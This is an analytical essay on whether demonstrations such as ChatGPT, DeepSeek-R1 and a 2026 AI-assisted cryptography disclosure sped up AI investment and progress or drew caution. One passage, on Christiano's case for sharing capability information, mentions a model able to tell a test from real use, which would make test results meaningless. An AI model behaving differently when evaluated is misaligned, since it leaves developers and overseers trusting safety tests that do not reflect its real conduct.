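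In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026), a researcher at the University of Fribourg, examined public statements like Nadella's from prominent technology figures, along with the websites of six chatbots and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis defines hype as a social process that uses emotion to spread an exaggerated and implausible promise of value, and argues that ChatGPT's release set off such a hype, which executives and journalists then kept going.

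Bareis finds four elements in the coverage. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although they generate plausible text and can get facts wrong. Reporters dwelt on the chatbots' strange and unsettling behaviour. The press and executives turned the competition between technology companies into a spectacle. Prominent figures described AI as salvation or apocalypse, and sometimes as both. In February 2023, for example, Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps "the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history".

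If Bareis is right, much of the response to ChatGPT was not a response to seeing it work. Using a chatbot gives an investor evidence about what it can do, while Altman's prediction is only the opinion of somebody who is raising money. Either could lead someone to invest, and the funding data don't show which did. Copying makes the cause even harder to identify, since people who follow the crowd may have seen neither the chatbot nor the prediction.

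The study shows how people talked about chatbots more clearly than it shows what effect the talk had. Bareis chose the public figures for their prominence, read one newspaper and did not measure investment. The judgement that the promises were implausible also depends on how AI develops, and some forecasts that seemed implausible in 2023 seem less so now. Thais places more of the blame on researchers, who have reason to exaggerate because funders expect novelty and quick results. These incentives existed before 2022, when, Thais notes, private AI investment was already 18 times its 2013 level.

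### Researchers who changed subject

*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) analysed 16,979 papers on language models posted to arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, between January 2018 and September 2023. In 2023, 49.5 percent of first authors had never before co-written an arXiv paper on natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language), up from 41 percent in 2022. Among last authors, who are usually the senior researchers, the share rose from 29 to 39 percent.

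Before this increase, the share of newcomers had been flat or falling for four years while the field grew. More than half of the new first authors had already published in another area, most often computer vision or machine learning. The others had no earlier paper on the site, and many were presumably students.

The newcomers tended to use language models in their own fields, such as software engineering, security and the natural sciences, and most were not trying to build better ones. Researchers with experience in language processing continued to work on improving, understanding and testing the models. Language models were the subject of 0.8 percent of the papers in arXiv's section on computers and society before 2023, and 16 percent in 2023. Papers about applications grew from 0.9 to 7 percent of all papers on language models. A good deal of research effort therefore moved to language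 models, but some of it, such as studies of how students use ChatGPT, does little to bring general AI closer.

ChatGPT was not the only cause of the change. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a month after Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers. LLaMA's weights soon leaked online, so people in universities suddenly had a good model that they could take apart and modify. Some of the newcomers were responding to this access. Movva and colleagues also searched for papers using keywords that included "ChatGPT", "GPT-4" and "LLaMA", so their search could easily find people who had applied a famous model to a new problem.

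The combined share of papers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3 percent in 2018 to 2022 to 13 percent in 2023, and Google's own share fell from 6.7 to 3.8 percent. Movva and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more secretive as competition grew. If so, a demonstration can slow the spread of techniques even as it attracts people to the field. But the companies' share could have fallen even if they published as much as before, because universities were publishing so much more. The figures also leave out researchers who joined a frontier lab in response to ChatGPT and stopped publishing, and they may have done the most to speed up AI.

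### DeepSeek-R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

ChatGPT's release led investors to value AI more highly. Two years later, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 seemed to show that AI was cheaper than they had thought. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips could match the best American models, AI companies might not need to buy so many chips. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

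The information behind the crash was already public. In late December DeepSeek had published a report on the model underlying R1, which put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. It released R1 on January 20. The crash came a week later, on the day that, according to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. As with ChatGPT, prices moved when many people noticed, some time after specialists could have known. The result of an event study can therefore depend heavily on its window, since one that followed shares for three trading days after R1's release would have missed the crash.

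In the threshold model, R1 lowered c, the cost of pursuing the prize. Each project then needs fewer chips, which frightened Nvidia's shareholders, but more projects become worth starting. If a model takes a tenth as many chips to train, and companies respond by training twenty times as many models, they will need twice as many chips as before. Nadella made this argument on the day of the crash, when Microsoft was about to spend tens of billions on data centres and stood to benefit if he was right.

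Hyperscalers invested $127 billion in the second quarter of 2025, 72 percent more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025). Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $416 billion for the whole year, up 66 percent from 2024. By July 2025, Nvidia had become the first public company worth $4 trillion.

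R1 did not necessarily cause the increase. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, the day after R1's release, so they must have prepared it earlier. Meta raised its budget three days later, before the crash. Companies had ordered chips and signed leases long in advance. One can conclude at most that R1 did not make them cut their plans, and that any savings it made possible were too small, or too quickly used up by new projects, to show in the totals.

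R1 also did little to attract private investors to China, where DeepSeek is based. Stanford HAI reports that private AI investment grew by 32 percent in China in 2025, to $12.4 billion, and by 160 percent in the United States, to $286 billion. These figures leave out the Chinese government's investment funds, which are large. In March 2025 China announced a state fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies, but planning for it had probably begun before R1's release six weeks earlier.

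Shareholders and executives have continued to disagree about how much to spend. In October 2026 Alphabet reported record capital spending of $51.4 billion for the quarter and told investors to expect a significant increase in 2027. Its shares fell by almost 13 percent the next day, partly because its search business was growing more slowly than analysts had expected (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

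## Estimates of how much time ChatGPT's release gained

In early 2023, two people estimated how much sooner general AI would arrive because OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who thought the perception gap would soon have closed anyway, estimated one to four weeks. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Both figures are guesses from a comment thread, but they gave enough of their reasoning for others to check it.

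The thread was about Christiano's post *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published on January 25, 2023. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT to give answers that people would rate highly. Christiano had worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Some AI safety researchers thought this work had made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that the work had made little difference to profits so far, and that others would have done it once it mattered commercially.

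### Ten billion dollars

Habryka found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success. His best guess was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Most of the money would come from Google's own budget and the wider industry.

Christiano first called this unreasonable. He argued that anyone who credited ChatGPT with so much would also have to credit GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and many other causes, and that together these would explain far more variation in AI investment than there actually was. He asked Habryka how large that variation was.

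Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. The total might vary by 50 percent from year to year, and about half of that variation, or $50 to $125 billion, might depend on which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that amount, which seemed reasonable to Habryka for the biggest AI product in years.

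Christiano then pointed out that they had both made a mistake, which made Habryka's estimate look less plausible than it was. When independent causes combine, the squares of their typical sizes add up, not the sizes themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². Each would account for only 1 percent of the variance. This makes Habryka's figure believable for a major product, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT had an effect of that size.

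Christiano had also not realised how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. On that definition, $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano said he would probably agree with it, though they still disagreed about time.

### One to four weeks, or eight to sixteen

Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 percent more investment would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed general AI by one to four weeks, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

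Habryka's estimate was higher for three reasons. The new money would go more directly toward general AI than most AI investment does, so each dollar might count for as much as three to five dollars of typical AI investment. Extra investment would probably attract more investment. There was also a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

When Reuters reported on February 1 that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million users, Habryka raised the estimate of its impact by half. That increase would put the time gained at 12 to 24 weeks. The news was good evidence that chatbots had a market, but it was little help in estimating how much of the resulting money would go to general AI.

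They also disagreed about why ChatGPT impressed people. Christiano thought it caused a stir because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use. He expected that the public would otherwise have noticed "sooner or later", probably when GPT-4 came out. Habryka thought at least half of ChatGPT's impact was due to RLHF, which made a chatbot easier to control and less likely to embarrass its owner. If Habryka was right, a company without RLHF might have had no chatbot fit to release, and the public could have taken longer to notice how good the models were.

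Microsoft's new Bing chatbot soon provided a partial test of how much RLHF mattered. It was sometimes hostile to users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka called the chatbot "economically unviable" and took it as evidence that RLHF mattered. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

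### From dollars to weeks

Neither of them wrote down a formula, but a simple one comes close to both estimates:

weeks gained = 52 × (extra investment ÷ total investment) × years × multiplier × returns

"Years" is how long the increase lasts. The multiplier is Habryka's allowance for money aimed at general AI. "Returns" is the percentage by which progress speeds up for each 1 percent increase in money.

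If the total is $350 billion, the middle of Habryka's range, an extra $10 billion is a 2.9 percent increase. If that increase lasts a year and speeds up progress by the same percentage, the field gains 2.9 percent of a year, or about a week and a half. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Values | Weeks gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.5 |
| Total investment | $500 billion or $200 billion | 1.0 or 2.6 |
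| Returns | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Multiplier | 3 or 5 | 4.5 or 7.4 |
| Duration | 15 weeks or 5 years | 0.4 or 7.4 |

The value of 0.45 for returns comes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the model to study progress at Anthropic. In the model, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. A company that can buy 10 percent more of both progresses 10 percent faster. If experienced researchers are scarce and it can buy only 10 percent more computing power, it progresses about 4.4 percent faster. The first year of a boom is probably closer to the second case, because new researchers take years to train.

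Habryka based the multiplier on a guess that a dollar spent on AI applications hastens general AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on building it. If all the new money went into building general AI, a multiplier of 3 to 5 would mean that between about a tenth and a quarter of ordinary AI investment was already going into building it, which seems plausible. If half the new money went into applications, the multiplier would fall to between 1.7 and 2.8. Many new companies did build applications after ChatGPT, so 5 is probably too high.

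Habryka's and Christiano's estimates both fit an increase in investment that lasts two years. With a multiplier of 4 and full returns, the formula gives 12 weeks, the middle of Habryka's range. With no multiplier and returns of 0.45, it gives 1.3 weeks, within Christiano's range for investment alone. On this reconstruction, Habryka and Christiano disagreed about what the money would buy, not about how long the increase would last.

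The estimates depend most on how long the extra investment lasted, because plausible values for duration vary more than those for anything else in the table. If it lasted only the fifteen weeks between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Habryka's other assumptions imply that ChatGPT's release gained 12 days, and Christiano's imply a little over one day. If ChatGPT raised investment by 2.9 percent for ten years, Habryka's assumptions imply a gain of more than a year, and Christiano's imply almost seven weeks.

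Christiano suggested that a better question was how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. Suppose GPT-4 would have set off the same surge fifteen weeks later. If the surge raised both total investment and progress by 20 percent, ChatGPT's release gained three weeks. Even if every later advance depended on the surge, the release could hardly have gained more than fifteen weeks, since the same events would have followed after that delay. Habryka's range of eight to sixteen weeks is close to that limit.

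The upper limit assumes that GPT-4 would have had the same effect without ChatGPT. It might not have, because ChatGPT's users gave GPT-4 a large audience. OpenAI could also have offered GPT-4 only to programmers, as it first did with GPT-3. Without a popular chatbot, the surge might not have come until a later product, and the limit would then be much higher.

### Whether a small head start grows

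The formula treats each week gained as permanent. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to arguments like Christiano's, objects that technological progress often looks exponential at first, so a small early push can have large consequences. In the discussion below it, one of its defenders gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which would grow to about $12 billion after ten years at 20 percent a year.

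Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that under exponential growth, compounding does not change the time gained. If capability doubles every year, a sudden 5 percent increase makes it reach any later level 3.7 weeks sooner, whether that level is two years away or ten. The gain in capability grows, but so does the field's weekly progress. Likewise, if all investment grows at the same rate, the extra $12 billion is the same share of the total as the original $2 billion was.

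Another commenter agreed with Shah about exponential growth but said hyperbolic growth, which could happen if AI does a growing share of AI research, might be different. In the simplest hyperbolic model, the growth rate rises in proportion to capability. A 5 percent jump then removes almost 5 percent of the remaining time, which is 25 weeks if the goal is ten years away and five weeks if it is two years away. An early demonstration would therefore matter more than a late one. Hyperbolic growth would make both estimates of ChatGPT's effect too low, but nobody in the thread tried to work out by how much.

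### What spending since 2023 can show

Habryka's guess about start-ups was very good, since private investment in AI companies came to $104 billion in 2023. The guess for large companies is harder to check, because the hyperscalers' $154 billion of capital spending that year includes warehouses and leaves out researchers' salaries. Another commenter in the thread thought $50 billion was more realistic for the four biggest companies combined. The commenter calculated that $50 billion each would pay for about 55,000 AI staff per company, plus their equipment, at companies with only 100,000 to 200,000 employees.

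These figures suggest a total of about $150 to $260 billion, near or below the bottom of Habryka's range. The same $10 billion would then be 4 to 7 percent of that total and would gain two to three and a half weeks for each year it lasted, before accounting for any multiplier or reduced returns.

The $10 billion figure is still a guess, and it now looks small because spending has grown so much since then. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026, or $10 billion every five days. The spending figures are consistent with ChatGPT being responsible for 2 percent of that, or about $15 billion in 2026 alone, and also with 20 percent, or almost $150 billion.

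### What better algorithms change

Higher spending may not have caused the progress. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan can see figures that outsiders have to estimate. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That is at most about 330 times as many as GPT-3 used, although the Claude models are far more capable.

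Kaplan's data also include three Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. The improvement came largely from later training, which includes reinforcement learning.

If algorithms matter so much, a larger budget may gain less time than Habryka thought. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms. If the share is 70 percent and extra money speeds up only the rest, a year of 2.9 percent more investment gains about three days instead of a week and a half. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If money also speeds up algorithmic progress, with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, the gain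 is about six days. Kaplan's statement therefore supports the lower estimate, but the money still matters.

Money can also be converted into time by calculating how long a developer would have to wait for better algorithms to provide the same benefit. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites research finding that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a 5 percent larger training budget provides the same benefit as waiting 16 days. The post's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year, which reduces the wait to between four and six days. That estimate measures progress in matching existing models with less computing power, so it may exaggerate progress at the frontier. The calculation also treats better algorithms as free, although investors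 pay for the research behind them.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would postpone the first stage of training its next model by six weeks while continuing its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated a similarly small effect: a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days. The estimate concerns one company and comes from a model whose estimates Lifland thinks are slightly too low. It suggests that shifting one important project by some weeks shifts AI progress overall by much less. This is also a reason not to read Cottier's six months for DeepMind and Google as six months for the whole field.

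### Why hindsight does not settle it

AI has progressed faster since ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the speedup to reasoning models such as o1.

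The demonstration effect of ChatGPT's release on the timing of o1 could be very large or close to zero. ChatGPT's popularity helped OpenAI raise money, and some of that money presumably paid for the experiments behind o1. But several laboratories were working on similar methods, and they might have succeeded at about the same time with smaller budgets.

The estimate depends on how much of the acceleration one attributes to ChatGPT. If it caused 1 percent of the faster growth over two years, the field gained three or four days. If it caused 10 percent, the gain was about five weeks, just above Christiano's range. If it caused half, the gain was more than seven months, well above Habryka's higher estimate. The capability index is the same in all three cases, and later data cannot show which is right.

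How fast AI has progressed is itself unclear. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that text prediction by OpenAI's models has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what the models can do show no comparable speed-up. Estimates of how many weeks ChatGPT's release gained could therefore differ considerably depending on the measure used.

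A useful comparison would need a similar field in which nothing like ChatGPT was released, but AI companies all over the world saw ChatGPT within days. Researchers can compare more exposed companies with less exposed ones, as the studies of share prices and start-ups did, but every frontier lab knew about the release. The best remaining evidence is a case in which one company chose not to give a demonstration.

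### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In the spring of 2022, the company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, but chose to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement from March 2023, Anthropic explained that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating them even when it did not publish the techniques behind them.

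OpenAI released ChatGPT about half a year later, and the surge began anyway. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, the same day as GPT-4, and explained that its model was by then no longer as far ahead of publicly available models.

The episode supports Christiano's view that the perception gap was going to close soon. Anthropic had a working chatbot but held it back, and OpenAI released ChatGPT within months. Anthropic's restraint may still have gained some time. If a release in June 2022 would have set off the same response 26 weeks earlier, with 2.9 percent more investment over those weeks, the formula gives a gain of about five days, or three weeks with a multiplier of 4.

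Anthropic may have delayed nothing, because few people outside the field had heard of it and its chatbot might not have become popular. Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google researchers, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022 without causing anything like the reaction to ChatGPT.

However, the case is weak evidence that somebody else would have released a chatbot like ChatGPT if OpenAI had not. Habryka refused to count Anthropic as an independent example of a company that used RLHF, because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of that project, had earlier started OpenAI's work on training language models this way. If all three efforts came from the same small group of people, one company's restraint is weak evidence of what would have happened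 without that group, or if all three companies had held back.

The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they worried that rivals would release their own chatbots first. If they had Claude in mind, it helped speed up ChatGPT's release even though Anthropic had kept it private.

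## Demonstrations that draw caution as well as money

Anthropic kept its first chatbot private partly to avoid speeding up AI. Paul Christiano worried less about publicity, and thought ChatGPT's release had sped up AI by only a few weeks. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he accepted that telling people what AI systems can do may increase investment, but argued that doing so still reduces the risk from powerful AI.

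Christiano wrote the post at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tested GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities and later became METR. The group had to decide how much to publish about its tests and about agents, which are language models set up to carry out long tasks on their own. Christiano wanted the group to publish more, even if some of the details helped others build slightly better agents.

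### What earlier knowledge could prevent

Christiano worried mainly that people underestimate AI. A company that underrates its own model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. A company that wrongly believes its model can't distinguish a test from real use may trust a meaningless test result. He also expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, so they would respond late if the evidence reached them late.

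He thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. By that guess, if better understanding cut the risk by 20 percent, the extra investment would add back only 2 to 4 percent.

Christiano thought the downside was small partly because he expected later progress to slow down in return. Early investment uses up the easy improvements, which makes further progress harder. He guessed that if better agents brought progress forward by a day, later progress would slow by half a day, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He also thought time would be more valuable later, when researchers could study more dangerous systems and governments would take them more seriously.

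If acceleration loses a day now, a fraction g of that day is regained later, and each later day is worth v days now, the net gain is gv − 1 days. When g is 0.5, the trade breaks even at a v of 2, which was Christiano's guess for technical safety research. If v is 4 instead, the net gain is equivalent to one day now. If g is zero, the whole day is lost.

g depends on what the money buys. Christiano chose 0.5 for agents because investors had neglected them. When companies compete for existing chips, he also expected a slowdown later, since the next expansion has to wait for new factories. But he thought g was well below zero for making more and better chips, meaning that faster production now also speeds up later progress. His argument therefore fits the competition for chips in 2023 better than a boom that lasts long enough to pay for new factories.

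Christiano also expected information to change policy more than it changed investment. People who build language models already know what the models can do, while officials had more to learn. The most eager developers were also already short of chips and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would add little. But investors are outsiders too, and share prices after ChatGPT suggest a wide gap between what even professional investors believed and what the models could do. Information that reaches officials will probably reach investors as well.

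### The case against wide release

ChatGPT's release is harder to defend on these grounds than a published test result. Safety researchers could already use closely related models through OpenAI's paid interface, and critics of the release say the chatbot did little to change safety research. It also attracted venture capital, which went mostly to general capabilities. On this view, the release mainly left safety researchers with less time to do their work.

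Its defenders reply that the public would not have become concerned about AI without a system it could try. They add that the hype and funding were coming anyway, and that it was better to have them early, while there was still time to regulate. The second reply weakens the first, because if the funding was inevitable, the public concern probably was too, and the release changed only the date of both. An earlier date helps if concern leads to effective rules faster than money leads to more capable models, and does harm if it doesn't.

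A test report also has fewer side effects than a popular product. In the threshold model, both can raise p, but a product with 100 million users also raises V. However, reports may lead companies to compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities. ARC Evals made it harder to compare companies this way by publishing how many agents had completed each task.

A more basic objection is that nobody has a workable plan for what to do when dangerous capabilities arrive. If so, better information would bring in more money without making anyone safer. Some safety researchers who hold this view would rather work on limiting capabilities now.

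### Caution after ChatGPT

Public warnings multiplied in the months after ChatGPT's release. On March 22, 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

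Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was among those who changed their minds, and he left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. MIT Technology Review reported that the new language models, especially GPT-4, had convinced him that machines would become much smarter than he had expected.

Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test new models. According to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, governments at the 2024 summit in Seoul set up a network of such institutes to share information about capabilities, and 16 AI companies signed safety commitments.

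As with AlphaGo and national AI plans, the timing does not show what caused these decisions. The European Union proposed its AI law in April 2021. On December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, its member states agreed to extend the law to general-purpose systems, but they had been discussing such rules for about a year.

The new public money for safety was tiny compared with investment in AI. Britain committed an initial £100 million, or about $125 million, to the task force that became its institute, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. The two sums equal about 0.13 percent of the $104 billion that private investors put into AI companies in 2023. This excludes charitable grants and the companies' own safety teams, but even ten times as much would be little more than 1 percent.

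Money is a poor measure of caution, however, because a rule that costs little to write can constrain a company that spends billions. In many of the new commitments, companies promise stricter precautions once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Open Philanthropy points out that these promises rely on accurate tests, and thinks testing is not on track to meet that need. This supports Christiano's case for learning more about what models can do.

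In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, with Britain's becoming the AI Security Institute, while private investment in AI more than doubled. The new names do not necessarily mean that the institutes do less testing.

### A forecast changed by mathematics

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives, said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

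Someone who follows AI for a living should already have a fairly accurate idea of what it can do, so the mathematical results probably gave even well-informed people new evidence. The results were also a better test than the translation machine of 1954, because mathematicians can check a proof without relying on its makers' claims. But AI may have improved so fast in mathematics partly because proofs are easy to check, and it may improve more slowly in fields where good work is harder to recognise.

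Patel's announcement is good evidence that results can change a belief, but it does not show that anyone changed their investments. It is also unclear whether such a belief makes people more likely to invest or to urge caution. Someone who comes to expect expert-level AI by 2030 could buy shares in chip makers, campaign for stricter rules, or do both.

### The cryptography announcement

Progress in mathematics also affects encryption, because most of it depends for its security on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models.

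The companies did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. They also decided to switch their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

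The announcement revealed that AI had helped find the weaknesses but almost nothing about how. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Those attacks did not affect any system in use, so there was less reason to keep the technique secret.

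Most of the December news was public before the companies issued their statement. On December 2 the NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance.

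British officials confirmed that the discovery existed and said there was "no immediate threat", according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. On December 3, the American standards agency, NIST, told organisations to speed up their move and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old standards. The December 5 statement therefore mainly added the names of two companies, the fact that each had found weaknesses separately, and their own new deadline.

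Some of the official response built on an order President Trump had signed in June to speed up the government's move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA and its partners said they had accelerated this work further as AI advanced. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

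#### The fall in Bitcoin's price

Bitcoin relies on cryptography to prove who owns each coin. On December 3, the day after the agencies' warning, its price fell about 13 percent and reached $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed much of the selling to fears about cryptographic security after the NSA's call.

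Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reported that Bitcoin dropped below that price early on December 5, to about half its November 4 level, and linked the fall to the warnings earlier in the week. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI came out on December 5, so it cannot explain most of the decline.

These prices imply that Bitcoin fell from about $82,000 on November 4 to about $58,000 just before the market reacted to the warning on December 3. It lost nearly 30 percent in those four weeks and about another 30 percent in the next two days. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, quotes an analysis that also cites a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, uncertainty about regulation and expectations of higher interest rates as causes. Those causes can explain much of the slow decline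 in November, but the sudden drop fits the warning better.

The drop is evidence that news of a discovery can move a market without revealing the technique, but not that it moved money into AI. Investors were selling an asset that the discovery might make less secure. The bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 Bitcoin forecast to $100,000, partly because a network with no central management could be slow to upgrade its encryption.

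#### What officials learned in private

The strongest official response began before the public announcement. According to a Reuters report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Anthropic had put its cryptography research on hold in October and Google had nearly stopped its own in November. OpenAI also paused, and all three acted at the NSA's request. As with the private demonstration of GPT-4 to Microsoft, the people with the most power to act saw the evidence early.

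Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA was also considering rules for future work. Researchers might need security clearances, and the agency might get to see important findings first (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it has more than one reason to want early access. The Reuters report came a day after the joint statement, but the agency had already shared its proposals with the companies.

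This example suggests that a demonstration can, to some extent, create concern without attracting a wave of funding. Private disclosure gave the government time to act while outsiders knew little. But the government could not tell everyone to replace their encryption without revealing that something was wrong with it, and the warning contained clues.

In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be a way to break a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the technical sense cryptographers use. Christopher Soghoian,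 a privacy and security specialist, collected these guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) and warned that they may be wrong.

A rival laboratory could use such clues to choose what to attack, much as Georgi Flerov inferred from the absence of physics papers that other countries were working on a bomb. However, if two companies found weaknesses separately, others might soon have found them anyway. In that case, secrecy would have gained little time, and a rival who learned from the announcement that the attack was possible would have gained little time too.

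Caution can also do harm. Soghoian fears that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption too quickly and break important systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. If that reading is right, the statement may have calmed some of the alarm that the earlier warnings caused. It is too early to know whether the episode will also persuade other governments to spend more on AI for code-breaking.

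### Warnings that attract builders

The cryptography statement was a warning, but investors and customers could also learn from it that the companies' unreleased models had abilities few human experts could match. Some people think warnings about AI have long had this effect. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.

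*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* uses the remark to argue that warnings of catastrophe and progress in AI reinforce each other. A talented engineer who hears that AI could be immensely powerful may want to build it, and an executive may see a huge business opportunity. In the threshold model, such a warning raises V, and perhaps p, even without a working system to show. Progress in turn makes the warnings more newsworthy. Yudkowsky had written about the danger for a long time, but he got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only after major advances.

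Most of the post's seven pieces of evidence only describe how the process could work. Altman's remark is the most specific, but it is an opinion from someone with an interest in the matter. He credits Yudkowsky, who is OpenAI's best-known type of critic, with helping to create the industry Yudkowsky wants to stop. Altman doesn't estimate what would have happened without him.

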